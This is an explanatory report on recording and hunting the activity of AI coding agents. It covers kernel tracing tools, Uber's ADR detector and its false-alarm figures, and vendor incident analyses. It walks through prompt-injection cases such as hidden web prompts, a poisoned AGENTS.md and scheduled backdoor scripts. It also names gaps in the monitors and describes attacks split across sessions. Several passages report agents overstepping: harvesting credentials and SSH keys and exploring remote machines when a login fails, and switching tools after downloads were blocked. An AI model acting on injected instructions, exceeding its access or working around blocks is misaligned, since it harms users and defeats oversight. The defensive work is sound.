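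A hook record is only a starting point for investigating an attack hidden in a script. The record of "npm test", for example, identifies the machine, the account and the time, and kernel tracing can show what the tests did next.

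## Recording files, processes and connections from the operating system

Every file access, new process and network connection goes through the kernel, whichever program requests it. A monitor in the kernel can therefore record events that a hook misses, such as a test opening the .env file during the search repair.

*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that attacks are also hard to hide from a monitor in the kernel. Rewording an injected instruction may fool a filter that reads text, but the agent still has to open the same file or make the same connection. A kernel monitor needs no changes to the model or the harness, so it also works for agents without hooks. Because it runs with higher privileges than the agent, injected text that takes over the agent can't easily turn it off. Their system also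 blocks actions, with success rates of 61.1–100% against injection attacks on four models.

### System calls and eBPF

A program can't open a file or contact a server by itself. It has to ask the kernel, and each such request is a system call. A few kinds cover most of what security staff want to know about an agent: *clone* and *fork* create a process, *execve* starts a program in it, *openat2* opens a file and *connect* opens a network connection. A simplified record of the test run might look like this:

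```
process 4102 (started by 4100)   execve    npm test
process 4107 (started by 4102)   execve    node run-tests.js
process 4107                     openat2   /home/dev/search/.env
process 4107                     connect   staging server
```

A hook's record doesn't include the last two lines. But even this record doesn't prove a leak. The process opened a file of passwords and then contacted a server, and it may have used one of them to log in to the staging database, which is what the file is for.

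On Linux, the usual way to collect such records is eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. An administrator attaches an eBPF program to a kernel event, such as the start of a new process, and the kernel runs the program each time that event occurs. Before the program is loaded, the kernel's verifier checks that it will finish, reads only memory it is allowed to read and uses the kernel's functions correctly. The verifier rejects any program it can't confirm is safe. An accepted program can store data between events in tables called maps, and pass records to an ordinary program outside the kernel for storage and analysis.

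The verifier makes a monitor much less likely to crash the machine, but it doesn't check whether the monitor records everything. Agent-Warden, for example, doesn't detect file access through io_uring, a newer Linux interface for queuing many operations at once, or access to files that a program has mapped into its memory. This activity still passes through the kernel, but not at the points Agent-Warden watches.

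A coding agent can generate many operating-system events in a short time. Hernández and Lo Prete (2026), in *AI coding agents are running on your machines*, describe a session captured by their employer, the security vendor Sysdig. In ten seconds, the agent went through its loop five times, running one shell command each time. The developer got a single response, while the kernel started programs 64 times, or about 13 times per command. Sessions in a larger collection averaged about 3,500 recorded events each.

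### Intent and action in separate records

A record of system calls does not include the prompt. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this the semantic gap. In its example, a developer asks an agent to tidy up some code. While looking up documentation, the agent reads a web page with hidden instructions and inserts a backdoor. The harness's log shows that a script ran successfully, and the system's log shows that a shell wrote to a file. Both entries are accurate, and neither looks wrong on its own.

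Some evidence suggests that it is worth combining records of system calls with the agent's own transcript. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, recorded both for 4,047 agent sessions, some ordinary and some containing one of 17 kinds of attack, and then tested ten detectors. Detectors that used only system calls could tell attacks from ordinary work, and those that used both records generally did better. Each kind of record helped reveal some attacks on which the other was weak. The system calls in a typical attack session closely resembled those in a typical harmless one, and most of the difference came from unusually extreme sessions.

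King and colleagues ran every session in its own fresh container with its own recorder, so they always knew which session an event belonged to. They leave three harder situations to future work: agents started directly on a shared machine, agents already running before the recorder starts, and agents inside code editors and desktop apps. Many developers' laptops fall into these categories, and there someone first has to work out which events belong to the agent, and then which prompt led to them.

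### How AgentSight joins the two records

AgentSight, an open-source tool from August 2025, collects the prompt and the system calls from outside the agent and then matches them. It does this in four steps:

1. It reads the model traffic. A harness encrypts its requests to the model provider, usually with a library such as OpenSSL. AgentSight attaches eBPF programs to the library's SSL_write and SSL_read functions, which handle the text just before encryption and just after decryption. This gives it the prompts and replies without a gateway or any help from the harness.
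2. It records system calls. Other eBPF programs record new processes, opened files and connections. AgentSight keeps a tree of the agent's processes and discards events from outside that tree while still in the kernel, which greatly reduces the volume.
3. It joins the two. Process lineage connects an action to the agent. A time window of 100–500 milliseconds connects it to the model's latest reply. Argument matching looks for a file name, web address or command from the reply in the system calls that follow.
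4. It sends the joined record to a second language model, with instructions to examine it as a security analyst would.

In the search repair, the model replies with a request to run "npm test", and the harness starts a shell with that command a fraction of a second later, so both the time and the text match. The test might open .env 40 seconds later, far outside the window, but its process descends from that shell, so tracing its lineage should still lead back to the reply.

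Zheng and colleagues argue that a monitor built on system interfaces should last longer than one built on agent frameworks, because the interfaces change much more slowly. This is convincing for system calls but less so for model traffic. The tool's documentation, eunomia-bpf's *AgentSight*, explains that Claude Code and Node.js carry their own copies of the encryption library inside their program files, so the tool has to find the right functions there. A vendor could make them harder to find in any new release. The documentation also warns that the captured data can include prompts, replies and file paths, so the monitor's database needs protection.

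### AgentSight's prompt injection test

In the main security test, Zheng and colleagues asked an agent to download and build a C project. The project's README directed the agent to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent followed the prompt, read a system file that lists the machine's accounts, and sent the contents to a server. AgentSight recorded everything from fetching the page to sending the file as 521 events and merged them into 37. The second model gave the session a high attack score because the agent's actions didn't fit its stated goal.

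A person can read 37 events in a few minutes, so the merging is useful even without the second model. The test covered only one attack, and Zheng and colleagues don't report how often the second model would flag an ordinary build. The second model also reads the decrypted traffic, including the hidden prompt, so an attacker could try to write text that misleads both models.

### When the join goes wrong

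Zheng and colleagues overstate their case when they write that their three signals together "definitively establish causal relationships". If two agents on one machine run the same test command within half a second of each other, the time and the text match both agents, and only lineage can distinguish them. Lineage may also fail to distinguish them when several agents share one process, as subagents can.

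In *ExecWeave*, Wong and Chen (2026) treat a link between a command and a process as an inference that needs its own evidence. A wrong link can be worse than none, because it may blame one agent for what another did. Their tool, also called ExecWeave, links a command to a process only if exactly one recorded process fits, and it labels the link as inferred.

They tested this rule on artificial event records. It worked as intended when several processes fitted the command. But when they removed the true process from the record and left one similar process, the tool could link the command to that process instead. A monitor that misses events can therefore cause false links as well as missing ones.

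### Labels that stay with files

AgentSight discards events from outside the agent's process tree. An agent can easily act outside that tree, for example by writing a file that another program runs later.

Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, avoid much of the matching by attaching a label inside the kernel. Their tool reads model traffic at the same encryption functions as AgentSight. When it recognises a new prompt, it gives the prompt a number and labels the process that sent it. The label then spreads according to fixed rules:

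- A new process inherits the label of the process that started it.
- When a labelled process writes a file, the file gets the label.
- When a process opens or runs a labelled file, the process gets the file's label.
- When a labelled process sends data over a connection, the label goes with the connection to a receiving process that AgentLoupe monitors.

The labels are stored in eBPF maps and don't change the files themselves. Each system event arrives with its label, so an analyst can retrieve all the events connected to a prompt by searching for one number.

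In Bao and colleagues' main example, an attacker gets an agent to write a script that gives the attacker remote control of the machine, and to add it to the system's list of hourly tasks. The agent finishes and exits. An hour later, the system's scheduler runs the script. The times in this table are illustrative:

| Event | AgentSight | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00: the agent writes the script and the schedule entry | Records both writes and links them to the model's reply | Records both writes and labels both files |
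| 10:05: the agent exits | Has no process left to follow | The files keep their labels |
| 11:00: the scheduler reads the entry and runs the script | Discards the events, because the scheduler doesn't descend from the agent | Passes the files' label to the processes that open and run them |
| 11:00: the script connects to the attacker | Discards this event too | Records the connection under the original label |

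Even if AgentSight recorded every process on the machine, it could still fail to link a script that the scheduler runs an hour later to the agent. The scheduler isn't descended from the agent's process, and an hour is thousands of times longer than AgentSight's time window. Matching the script's name might suggest a connection, but another file could have the same name.

When Bao and colleagues ran the attack, with the "attacker" on the same machine, AgentLoupe produced 165 log entries across five exchanges with the model and linked the final connection to the original request. Bao and colleagues didn't run AgentSight on the same attack, and they list such comparisons as future work. AgentSight's failure follows clearly from its published design, though, so a test would probably confirm it.

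### An instruction file read in a later session

In the second case, an agent poisoned an instruction file, AGENTS.md, by adding an instruction for future agents to run a certain command whenever the user made an ordinary request. An agent in a later session read the file and, when the user asked for something harmless, ran the command without mentioning it. The command only printed a message.

The later session's process took on the file's label when it opened AGENTS.md. When the user then typed a new prompt, AgentLoupe gave that prompt its own number and recorded a link to the earlier one. This keeps the two requests separate but lets an analyst trace the second session's command back to AGENTS.md and then to the session that wrote that file. The whole case took 126 log entries.

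A record like this could save a lot of work after an attack through an instruction file, because the harness's own log might show only that the agent read AGENTS.md. It would help less with the file that Forever Security found in a customer's Downloads folder, because AgentLoupe's labels begin with a prompt to a model, so a file that a browser saved would have no label.

### Too many labels, or too few

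Labels can spread too far, a problem researchers call dependency explosion. If the scheduler takes a label from one poisoned entry and passes it to every job it starts afterwards, backups and software updates might all appear to come from one prompt within a day.

To limit false links, AgentLoupe starts a new label for each independent prompt, does not replace a newer label with an older one, and blocks labels from other sessions while still recording the link. Users can also exclude noisy files or set labels to expire. Expiry reduces false links, but an attacker may benefit if a label expires before the malicious file runs.

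Bao and colleagues haven't measured how often AgentLoupe makes false links or misses true ones. Their only evidence is the two cases, both of which they designed. The second model they use to assess each trace gave its findings confidence scores of 0.95 and 0.90, but these are the model's own estimates, and Bao and colleagues haven't checked its accuracy either. The tool is a good solution to the specific problem of delayed actions, but how it would perform over a month on a busy laptop is unknown.

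Agent-Warden, a tool by Cui and colleagues, provides some independent support for the idea. It also passes labels between processes and files, but it doesn't read model traffic, so it can trace an action to an agent but not to a prompt. In their test, an agent's script wrote and renamed a file, and an unrelated program read it later. Agent-Warden reconstructed the chain in all 30 runs with each of its two ways of storing labels, on two kinds of processor. Because the agent followed a predefined script, the result shows that the mechanism is repeatable, but not how accurate it is in ordinary work.

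Cui and colleagues describe two further weaknesses. Their file labels disappear when the machine restarts, and may also disappear when it runs low on memory. When a child process ends, its parent takes on the child's label even if the parent used nothing the child produced, so some false links are unavoidable.

### What recording costs

Zheng and colleagues summarise AgentSight's overhead as less than 3%. This is an average of 2.9% over three tasks, two of which took longer than that suggests. Bao and colleagues measured AgentSight again alongside AgentLoupe. The figures are the extra time each task took:

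| Task | AgentSight, first test (three runs) | AgentSight, second test (five runs) | AgentLoupe (five runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling a program | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

The two tests used different machines, models and projects. With so few runs, differences of a percentage point or two mean little. When Bao and colleagues turned off AgentLoupe's label-passing, the compilation finished 0.1% faster than with no monitoring, which can only be chance. With label-passing on, it took 24.8 seconds instead of 23.0.

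Agent-Warden added 0.2–3.5% overhead in an artificial workload that repeatedly started programs and wrote files. None of this overhead would bother most developers. Storing and protecting the records is probably a greater burden for a company.

### Rules for coding agents

Sysdig's Hernández and Lo Prete ran Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex, recorded their system calls, and wrote rules for Falco, the monitoring program behind Prempti. The rules check system calls, without using any record of the prompt. The kernel can't detect prompt injection, which happens inside the model, but a hijacked agent still has to make system calls to do any damage. A rule against those calls applies however the agent was hijacked.

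The rules first have to recognise an agent. Codex runs as its own program, Gemini CLI runs inside Node.js, and Claude Code runs as a packaged version of Bun, a system similar to Node.js. A rule that checked only for "node" would also match many other programs on a developer's machine, so the researchers mapped each agent's installation paths and process lineage.

They then wrote rules for four kinds of event:

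- Somebody installs a coding agent. This is mainly for inventory.
- A program other than the agent reads or writes the agent's settings folder, which can hold login tokens and session data.
- The agent reads a sensitive file.
- Somebody starts the agent with an option that turns off its safety controls. This alert arrives before the agent has done anything.

The usual alternative is to record a program's normal behaviour and raise an alert when it does something new. This can work very well for programs with a narrow job. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026), in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, traced system calls while software loaded and ran machine learning models, and observed no false alarms in their tests. But a coding agent, which Hernández and Lo Prete compare to an interactive user, may legitimately run almost any program and read almost any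 file, so its normal behaviour is too varied for this to work easily.

The four fixed rules are a sensible start. The second is especially sensible because few other programs have a good reason to read an agent's login tokens. Sysdig sells the rules as part of its product and says it tuned them on production systems, but Hernández and Lo Prete publish no rates of false alarms or missed attacks.

Another vendor's data suggests that false alarms could be a problem. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) examines a week of alerts from Windows computers in June 2026. Coding agents were setting off Sophos' rules, which were written for human attackers. Counted by the number of machines affected, rules about stolen credentials accounted for 56.2% of the blocked activity, and rules about suspicious ways of running programs for 28.8%. Sophos gives only shares, so the figures don't show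 how many machines had such alerts.

Many of the examples appear harmless. One popular add-on decrypts the browser's stored login data so that the agent can use the browser. Some malware steals passwords the same way. In another case, Codex tried to download Python from its official website with a built-in Windows tool. When Sophos blocked that, Codex tried several variations and then a different tool. Attackers also switch tools when blocked, and until recently analysts could treat such persistence as a sign of a human intruder.

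Sophos plans to relax some rules but keep others, because decrypting browser passwords is risky whoever does it. Seeing the prompt would help an analyst understand the first alert if it included a request to test a website in the browser, though that request wouldn't make the add-on any safer.

### macOS and Windows

The eBPF tools above run on Linux, but many developers use macOS or Windows. On those systems, AgentSight relies on the agents' own session files, so its record is no longer independent of the harness. It can't trace Cursor through eBPF at all. Prempti runs on all three systems, but Grasso's *Introducing Prempti* recommends Falco's kernel monitoring on Linux for anything below the level of a tool call.

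macOS and Windows have their own ways to record system activity:

| System | Source | What it records | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | eBPF | Processes, files, connections and, with extra work, model traffic | Needs administrator rights |
| macOS | Endpoint Security | More than a hundred kinds of event, including new processes and opened files | Needs Apple's permission, administrator rights and access to all files |
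| macOS 27 | Endpoint Security for child processes | Events from the monitoring program and the processes below it | Needs Apple's permission and can't follow processes outside that tree |
| Windows 11 | Sysmon | New processes with their full commands and, optionally, connections | Doesn't provide a general record of which files a program reads |

Apple's *Endpoint Security* describes an interface that can report events and let a security program approve them before they happen. Apple said in 2022 that the interface covered over a hundred kinds of event. Programs must meet demanding requirements to use it because they can observe every user's files.

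macOS 27 adds a narrower version. According to Apple's *es_new_descendants_client(_:_:)*, a program can monitor the processes it has started, and everything those processes start, without administrator rights or the user's privacy approval. It can also approve or block their actions. In a discussion on Apple's developer forum, *Is there some tutorial for the new `es_new_descendants_client` function?*, the Apple engineer Kevin Elliott gives constraining AI agents as the most obvious use. Another Apple engineer calls agents the main use the company has in mind, because fixed sandboxes suit them badly.

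A harness, or a small program that starts the harness, could use this to record what the tests do during the search repair. Like AgentSight, though, it would miss a task that an agent schedules and the system runs an hour later, because the new process doesn't descend from the monitor. To record that process, a company would need the full version of Endpoint Security, and some other way to connect the process to the agent.

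Sysmon, once a separate download, is now an optional part of Windows 11. Microsoft's *Sysmon Overview* explains that Sysmon writes events to the Windows log but doesn't analyse them. Because Windows reuses process numbers, Sysmon gives each process a unique identifier, so an analyst can reliably trace which process started which. For the search repair, it would show that the test suite started and, if the company turns on connection logging, which servers the suite contacted. It wouldn't show an ordinary read of the .env file.

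Microsoft also sells more complete monitoring. Shteinberg (2026), in *The next frontier in endpoint security*, announced a preview of Microsoft Defender that finds more than 20 kinds of agents on Windows and macOS. Analysts can search information about those agents together with records of processes, files and connections. Defender can also block prompt injection, but Microsoft says it does this through the agents' own hooks. This blocking has the same gaps as other hooks, and in June 2026 it supported only Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI.

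A program could also repeatedly check which processes are running, a method that works on every system. ExecWeave includes such a collector, and Wong and Chen tested how much it missed. The collector detected a process lasting about 16 milliseconds in 18 of 30 attempts when it checked every 20 milliseconds, but never when it checked every 500 milliseconds. At the slower rate, it also missed a process lasting a quarter of a second in 17 of 30 attempts, and many of the small programs an agent starts finish faster than that.

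The collector also made Wong and Chen's three test workloads take between 62.3% and 408.8% longer. They measured it only on Linux, so its performance on macOS and Windows could be better or worse. But a collector that checks at intervals will miss short-lived processes on any system. Their test of false links shows that a missing process can lead an analyst to blame the wrong one.

A company with Macs and Windows computers might do better to move the agent's commands into a small Linux virtual machine, like the ones in Willison's prototypes, and run an eBPF monitor there. The monitor would encounter fewer unrelated processes, and it would show the company some of the activity inside the virtual machine that its EDR software can't see. The company would still need a separate record of anything that runs outside the virtual machine, such as the harness itself or a local MCP server.

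## Finding attacks and leaks across many sessions

When prompts, tool calls and system events are in one record, an analyst can reconstruct a suspicious session in detail. But the analyst has to find the session first, and that takes most of the effort in a company whose agents run thousands of sessions a day. Threat hunting means searching records for signs of an attack that no alert has reported. For coding agents, it usually means searching many sessions on many machines at once.

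### Questions that need more than one trace

An analyst reading a single trace usually starts from an alert and works out what happened, while a threat hunter starts from a suspicion, for example that somebody is stealing keys through agents, and looks for machines where it may be true. A single trace can show that an agent read an SSH key and then contacted a server. The connection is suspicious if no other computer in the company has ever contacted that server, and the hunter needs records covering those computers to check.

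| Question | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Which machines ran an agent that read a key and then contacted a new address? | File reads and connections with times and session IDs, and a history of addresses |
| Where else did an agent load this skill or instruction file? | The name, location and hash of everything each session loaded |
| Which sessions contain a credential that has leaked? | Prompts and tool results |
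| Who runs agents with approval prompts switched off? | The permission mode of each session |
| Do several harmless-looking sessions add up to an attack? | Prompts and tool calls from all of them, in order |

The records need the same fields whichever agent produced them. Uber's *ADR Sensor* documents an open-source collector from the ride-hailing company that converts the local files of six products, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, into one format. Each session becomes a record with the computer, the user, the project folder and the conversation, and each tool call has a name, arguments and a result. Once a company has gathered these records in one place, an analyst could start on the first question like this:

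```python
for event in events:
    for message in event.chat_history:
        for tool in message.tools:
            if ".ssh" in str(tool.arguments):
                print(event.hostname, event.username, event.session_id)
```

A search for sessions in which a tool call mentioned the folder for SSH keys will include those where a developer only wanted help with a login error, and it will miss a test script that opened a key by itself. To find out which machines then contacted a new address, the analyst also needs connection records from the operating system.

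Real attacks account for a tiny share of the alerts that agents trigger. In *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, Intezer (2026), a security vendor, reviewed roughly 16.9 million alerts, including about 73,000 from AI tools and agents. It classed 94.1% of the AI-related alerts as noise, 5.8% as genuine risks, such as an agent running without its permission safeguards, and 0.02% (around 15 alerts) as real attacks. The monthly number of AI-related alerts grew almost eightfold between February and June 2026. These figures leave out attacks that set off no alert, which are the ones threat hunters look for.

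### How Uber's ADR works

The collector is part of a larger system, Agentic AI Detection and Response (ADR). Li, Hu and colleagues presented the system in *ADR* (2026) at the MLSys conference, by which time Uber had run it for more than ten months. The paper gives both benchmark results and figures from daily use, which few vendors publish together.

The sensor runs once an hour on employees' MacBooks. The version that Li and colleagues describe rebuilds each session from files that Cursor, Cline and Claude Code already keep on disk. It recovers the prompts, the model's reasoning, and the calls to MCP tools and their results. It also lists the configured MCP servers and installed packages. A run takes 0.182 seconds on average. Uber keeps the records for 13 months, so analysts can go back to old sessions when they learn of a new threat, long after Claude Code would have deleted its own files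 by default.

An agent has plenty of time to alter its session files in the hour between runs. Li and colleagues still prefer local files to a gateway, which they say requires changes to the agents, doesn't work with streamed replies and misses context such as the installed packages. However, all of Uber's MCP traffic now goes through a gateway with more than 1,000 servers behind it, according to QCon San Francisco's *Running Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* (2026). Li and colleagues seem to object to relying on a gateway for detection.

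ADR then checks each session in up to two steps. In the first, a language model (GPT-4o in the published tests) quickly scans the session for phrases typical of prompt injection, requests that involve credentials or permissions, and steps that are harmless alone but risky together. It is supposed to send anything doubtful to the second step.

A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, examines the doubtful sessions more slowly. It can read an MCP tool's source code to see what the tool does, consult a list of known attack techniques, and check Uber's security policies. In one example from the paper, a user asks for a summary of a ticket in Jira, an issue tracker, and the agent reads SSH keys and sends a web request. Developers' agents have good reasons to do both, but neither action fits this request.

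Access to source code helped the most. Without it, the share of attacks that ADR found in Uber's benchmark fell from 67% to 57%. Removing the policies made almost no difference.

The quick check settled 40.7% of the benchmark tasks by itself, at 1.7 cents and 2.3 seconds each. Tasks that went through both checks cost 2.9 cents and took about 30 seconds each. At the average of 2.4 cents, 200,000 sessions a day would cost $4,800, if real sessions resemble the benchmark's. When Li and colleagues removed the quick check, the average rose to 3.1 cents, and ADR found about 81% of the attacks instead of 67%. The quick check therefore seems to have discarded about one attack in seven, although it is meant to let almost nothing dangerous through.

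A separate program, the Explorer, looks for attacks that ADR might miss before Uber puts a new version into use. One AI agent invents variants of known attacks, another tries them in a sandbox, and a third adds the most useful ones to the list that the slower check consults. The Explorer scores each variant with this formula:

F = ε × σ × τ^1.2

ε is how far the attack gets, σ is how harmless it looks, and τ is how much damage it could do. Because the three are multiplied, a variant that fails completely scores zero however dangerous it would have been. The exponent on τ gives damage extra weight, so doubling τ multiplies the score by about 2.3. The search builds each round from the best variants of the previous one, and each round is smaller than the last, so the search ends.

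ADR's two checks each judge only one session at a time, but analysts can search its records across sessions.

### A hook that blocks secrets

The most common real problem at Uber was leaked credentials. ADR found hundreds of serious cases, in 26 categories, where somebody had accidentally shared a credential outside the company's network. There were soon too many alerts to review by hand. The credential had often already left the network by the time an alert arrived, so the security team had to get the credential's owners to replace it.

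Uber therefore added a hook to Cursor and Claude Code that checks each prompt, without using a language model, before the agent receives it. The hook searches for text that matches the patterns of known types of keys and for high-entropy strings, which look random, as keys usually do. If it finds either, it can block the prompt.

The hook flagged 212 different strings across hundreds of thousands of sessions, and 206 of them were real credentials, a precision of 97.2%. Li and colleagues don't report how many secrets the hook missed, so we can't calculate what share it caught. A check on prompts also misses passwords that the agent reads by opening the .env file itself, because they enter the conversation as a tool result after the prompt has passed.

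Even so, this is probably the easiest part of ADR for another company to copy, because it takes few resources to run, acts before a leak happens and rarely interrupts anyone by mistake. The company would have to write its own version, because Uber's public repository, *ADR*, leaves out the prevention layer and the Explorer.

### How large the deployment is

Published figures for ADR's daily load range from 10,000 sessions to more than 200,000:

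| Source | Machines | Sessions a day |
|---|---|---|
| The paper | Over 7,200 | Over 10,000 |
| The authors' conference slides | 30,000 | Over 200,000 |
| A post by Uber's chief technology officer, August 2026 | "Thousands" | Over 50,000 |

The lowest figure is the oldest. According to Hu, Li and colleagues' slides, *ADR* (2026), Uber first had 10,000 sessions in a day on 28 October 2025. It had passed 100 a day only that April. From February to August 2026, according to QCon San Francisco, the number of people using agents each week grew sevenfold and their weekly requests grew 9.4-fold.

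Growth can't explain the gap between the other two figures, because the smaller one is more recent. The slides, from a conference in May, give over 200,000 sessions a day, while the later post, reported in State of AI's *Uber Open-Sources The Security System It Built* (2026), gives over 50,000. The larger figure may include the internal automation and customer support agents that ADR also monitors, and "over 50,000" may be a cautious minimum. The safest conclusion is that Uber had at least 50,000 sessions a day by mid-2026, and over 200,000 by its security team's own count.

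The results from daily use in the paper come from the smaller deployment. Nobody has published a similar breakdown for 200,000 sessions.

### What Uber found in daily use

Hu and colleagues report that prompt injection was "surprisingly rare in production" and recommend no action against it for now. Attacks through packages and skills were not rare and were increasing quickly. Some other problems came from agents doing too much. In one type of case, an agent can't log in because a certificate has expired. Instead of asking the user to log in again, as it should, it collects credentials from wherever it can, sets off EDR alerts, finds SSH keys and starts exploring remote development machines.

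They also confirm the approval fatigue that surveys suggest. Some employees approve more than 50 actions in a session, and many consistently run agents without approval prompts or a sandbox.

The finding about prompt injection deserves some caution because ADR can count only the attacks that it or an analyst recognises. But it did well in tests, catching all 38 attacks in AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection. In a separate staged attack, a malicious email created a Jira ticket with hidden instructions. Cursor read the ticket, opened local configuration files and sent out credentials. ADR flagged the injected text, the access to credentials and the transfer. If injection were common at Uber, ADR should have found more of it.

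### What ADR-Bench measures

Li and colleagues also built a benchmark, ADR-Bench, from attacks in earlier benchmarks, public incidents and Uber's own experience. It has 302 tasks, 42 malicious and 260 benign. The tasks use 133 MCP servers and average 28.5 tool calls each. The attacks cover 17 techniques, grouped into five tactics. ADR found 28 of the 42 attacks and raised no false alarms on the benign tasks.

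| Tactic | Example | Attacks found |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access and execution | Injected instructions or a malicious package | 13 of 19 |
| Permission abuse | Using more access than a tool should have | 1 of 5 |
| Security control bypass | A malicious tool that takes the place of a trusted one | 5 of 5 |
| Reasoning and data manipulation | False data that misleads the agent | 5 of 9 |
| Operational impact | Exhausting a system's resources | 4 of 4 |

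Detecting only one of five permission-abuse attacks is a bad result, but five attacks are too few for a reliable rate. The result is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%. Permission abuse may be hard to detect because the agent is misusing access it has been granted, so each step is permitted and may look like ordinary work. Limiting that access beforehand would prevent much of the abuse. A company that gives its agents broad access because it has a detector may therefore be relying on the detector where it is weakest.

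ADR did much better than three published detectors that Li and colleagues ran on the same tasks. ALRPHFS, which compares behaviour with known attack patterns, found 17 attacks and raised 34 false alarms. GuardAgent, which checks behaviour against written policies, found nine attacks and raised 30 false alarms. LlamaFirewall, Meta's guardrail software, found eight attacks and raised 40 false alarms. Uber designed both the benchmark and ADR, and the other three detectors ran with default or recommended settings, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere. On AgentDojo, ALRPHFS found 32 of the 38 attacks and raised three false alarms, the same number as ADR.

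### Why half of the production alerts were false

Uber's analysts labelled 34% of ADR's alerts in daily use as true, 49% as false, and 17% as true but harmless. Most of that last group came from Uber's own security testers, who attack the company's systems on purpose.

ADR's zero false alarms on the benchmark and 49% in production are consistent because the first is a share of benign tasks and the second is a share of alerts. If ADR sent analysts 100 out of 10,000 sessions a day, the 49 false alarms would be about 0.5% of all sessions. A detector with that error rate would have roughly a one-in-four chance of getting through 260 benign tasks without a mistake. Li and colleagues don't give the number of alerts, so the real rate could be higher or lower.

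Attacks make up 13.9% of the tasks in ADR-Bench, but in production most kinds of attack, other than leaks of credentials and other data, are extremely rare. If a detector's error rates stay the same when attacks are rarer, a larger share of its alerts will be false alarms.

Real benign work is also harder to judge than the benign tasks in the benchmark. Li and colleagues used GPT-4 to write new benign tasks for the benchmark, whereas most of the false alarms at Uber came from long sessions in which an agent analysed a large codebase. Li and colleagues argue that many of these alerts were cautious referrals of complicated sessions, not false alarms in the benchmark's sense, but an analyst still had to read them.

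### The arithmetic of false alarms

A false-alarm rate that sounds tolerable in a paper can make a detector useless at a large company. The table applies the benchmark results to 10,000 benign sessions a day:

| Detector | False alarms on 260 benign tasks | Rate | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| ADR without the quick check | 2 | 0.8% | About 77 |
| GuardAgent | 30 | 11.5% | 1,150 |
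| ALRPHFS | 34 | 13.0% | 1,300 |
| LlamaFirewall | 40 | 15.3% | 1,530 |

At ten minutes per alert, checking GuardAgent's false alarms would take 24 analysts a full working day.

ADR's result of no false alarms in 260 benign tasks also leaves its true false-alarm rate uncertain. If the tasks are independent and the true rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^260, which is about 7% when p is 1%. The usual 95% upper limit on the rate is 1.15%, which would mean 115 false alarms a day on 10,000 daily sessions, or 2,300 on 200,000.

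On AgentDojo, ADR raised three false alarms on only 55 benign tasks, a rate of 5.5%. At Uber, that rate would mean about 550 false alarms a day. AgentDojo's tasks are less like Uber's work, but the result shows how much the false-alarm rate depends on the choice of benign tasks.

The share of alerts worth reading also depends on how common attacks are. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 sessions contain an attack and ADR finds 67% of them. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, analysts would get about seven real alerts and 100 false ones. With a rate of 0.1%, they would get the same seven real alerts but only about ten false ones. Finding every attack would add just three real alerts, so reducing false alarms affects the analysts' workload much more. This supports Uber's decision to keep the quick check, even though it makes ADR miss some attacks. But another company could reasonably drop the check if extra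 alerts would cause it little trouble and a single missed attack would do it a lot of harm.

### Elastic's hunt on one Mac

Many hunts end with a suspicious sequence and no verdict. Elastic describes one from July 2026, on a developer's Mac with Claude Code. Two separate leads pointed to the machine on 23 July. One started from a domain with a bad reputation on VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts on files and addresses, which a process descended from the agent had contacted. The other started from alerts about behaviour, including one for AI tools that install something to keep a program running. Together with older records, they produced this timeline:

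| Date | What the records contain |
|---|---|
| 20 July | Alerts about tunnel and VPN programs on the machine |
| 21 July | A script contacts an analytics service, and a general-purpose utility touches Claude Code's memory file for a project |
| 22 July | A sharp rise in alerts about programs that AI tools started |
| 23 July | Under Claude Code, shells log in to a web application through a public tunnel address, download figures such as advertising spending, open another tunnel and install LaunchAgents |

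A tunnel connects a program on a laptop to an outside service, which gives the program a public web address without any change to the firewall. Developers use tunnels to show unfinished work to colleagues, and attackers use them to get back into a machine. A LaunchAgent is a macOS setting that starts a program when the user logs in. In this case, LaunchAgents kept the tunnels running and checked every minute that they still worked.

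Separate rules covered the odd domain, the tunnel service, a search for running processes and the LaunchAgents, but none covered the whole sequence. The rule for programs that AI tools start also fires when an agent runs a routine Git command, so it couldn't distinguish the sequence from ordinary work. Sophos had a similar problem because ordinary agent activity resembled an intruder's.

The sequence has two plausible explanations. An intruder may have used the agent to reach an internal application and keep a way back in. The agent ran with permission prompts bypassed, sent a password to an anonymous tunnel address, and tried the login page repeatedly, much as malware checks in with its controller. Alternatively, a developer may have asked Claude Code to put a small advertising dashboard online and keep it there, which would explain the tunnels, the login test and the LaunchAgents equally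 well.

Elastic leaves the question open. The harmless explanation seems a little more likely, since the session appears to publish a local application and then test it. The developer's request would probably have shown which explanation was right, but the hunt relied on endpoint records. Even if nobody meant harm, an administration page ended up on the open internet with its password visible in the command record, which would justify a call to the developer.

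Only the older records show that tunnel programs had been on the machine for days before the session of 23 July, which makes the activity look more deliberate. But searching more days also turns up more coincidences, which could mislead. Elastic acknowledges that alerts about commercial VPN programs are often noise, so the events of 20 July may be unrelated to the rest.

### Attacks spread over many sessions

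An attacker can also divide the work so that no single session looks wrong. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026), one scenario starts with a question about which data sources an agent can use. Later sessions have the agent read a configuration file, summarise it and, in the last session, send the summary to an outside address. Each request comes with a believable reason. Attackers used a similar method in an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. They divided an intrusion into harmless-looking steps and convinced the agent that it was doing authorised security testing, but they were using the agent against other organisations, not attacking a developer's own agent.

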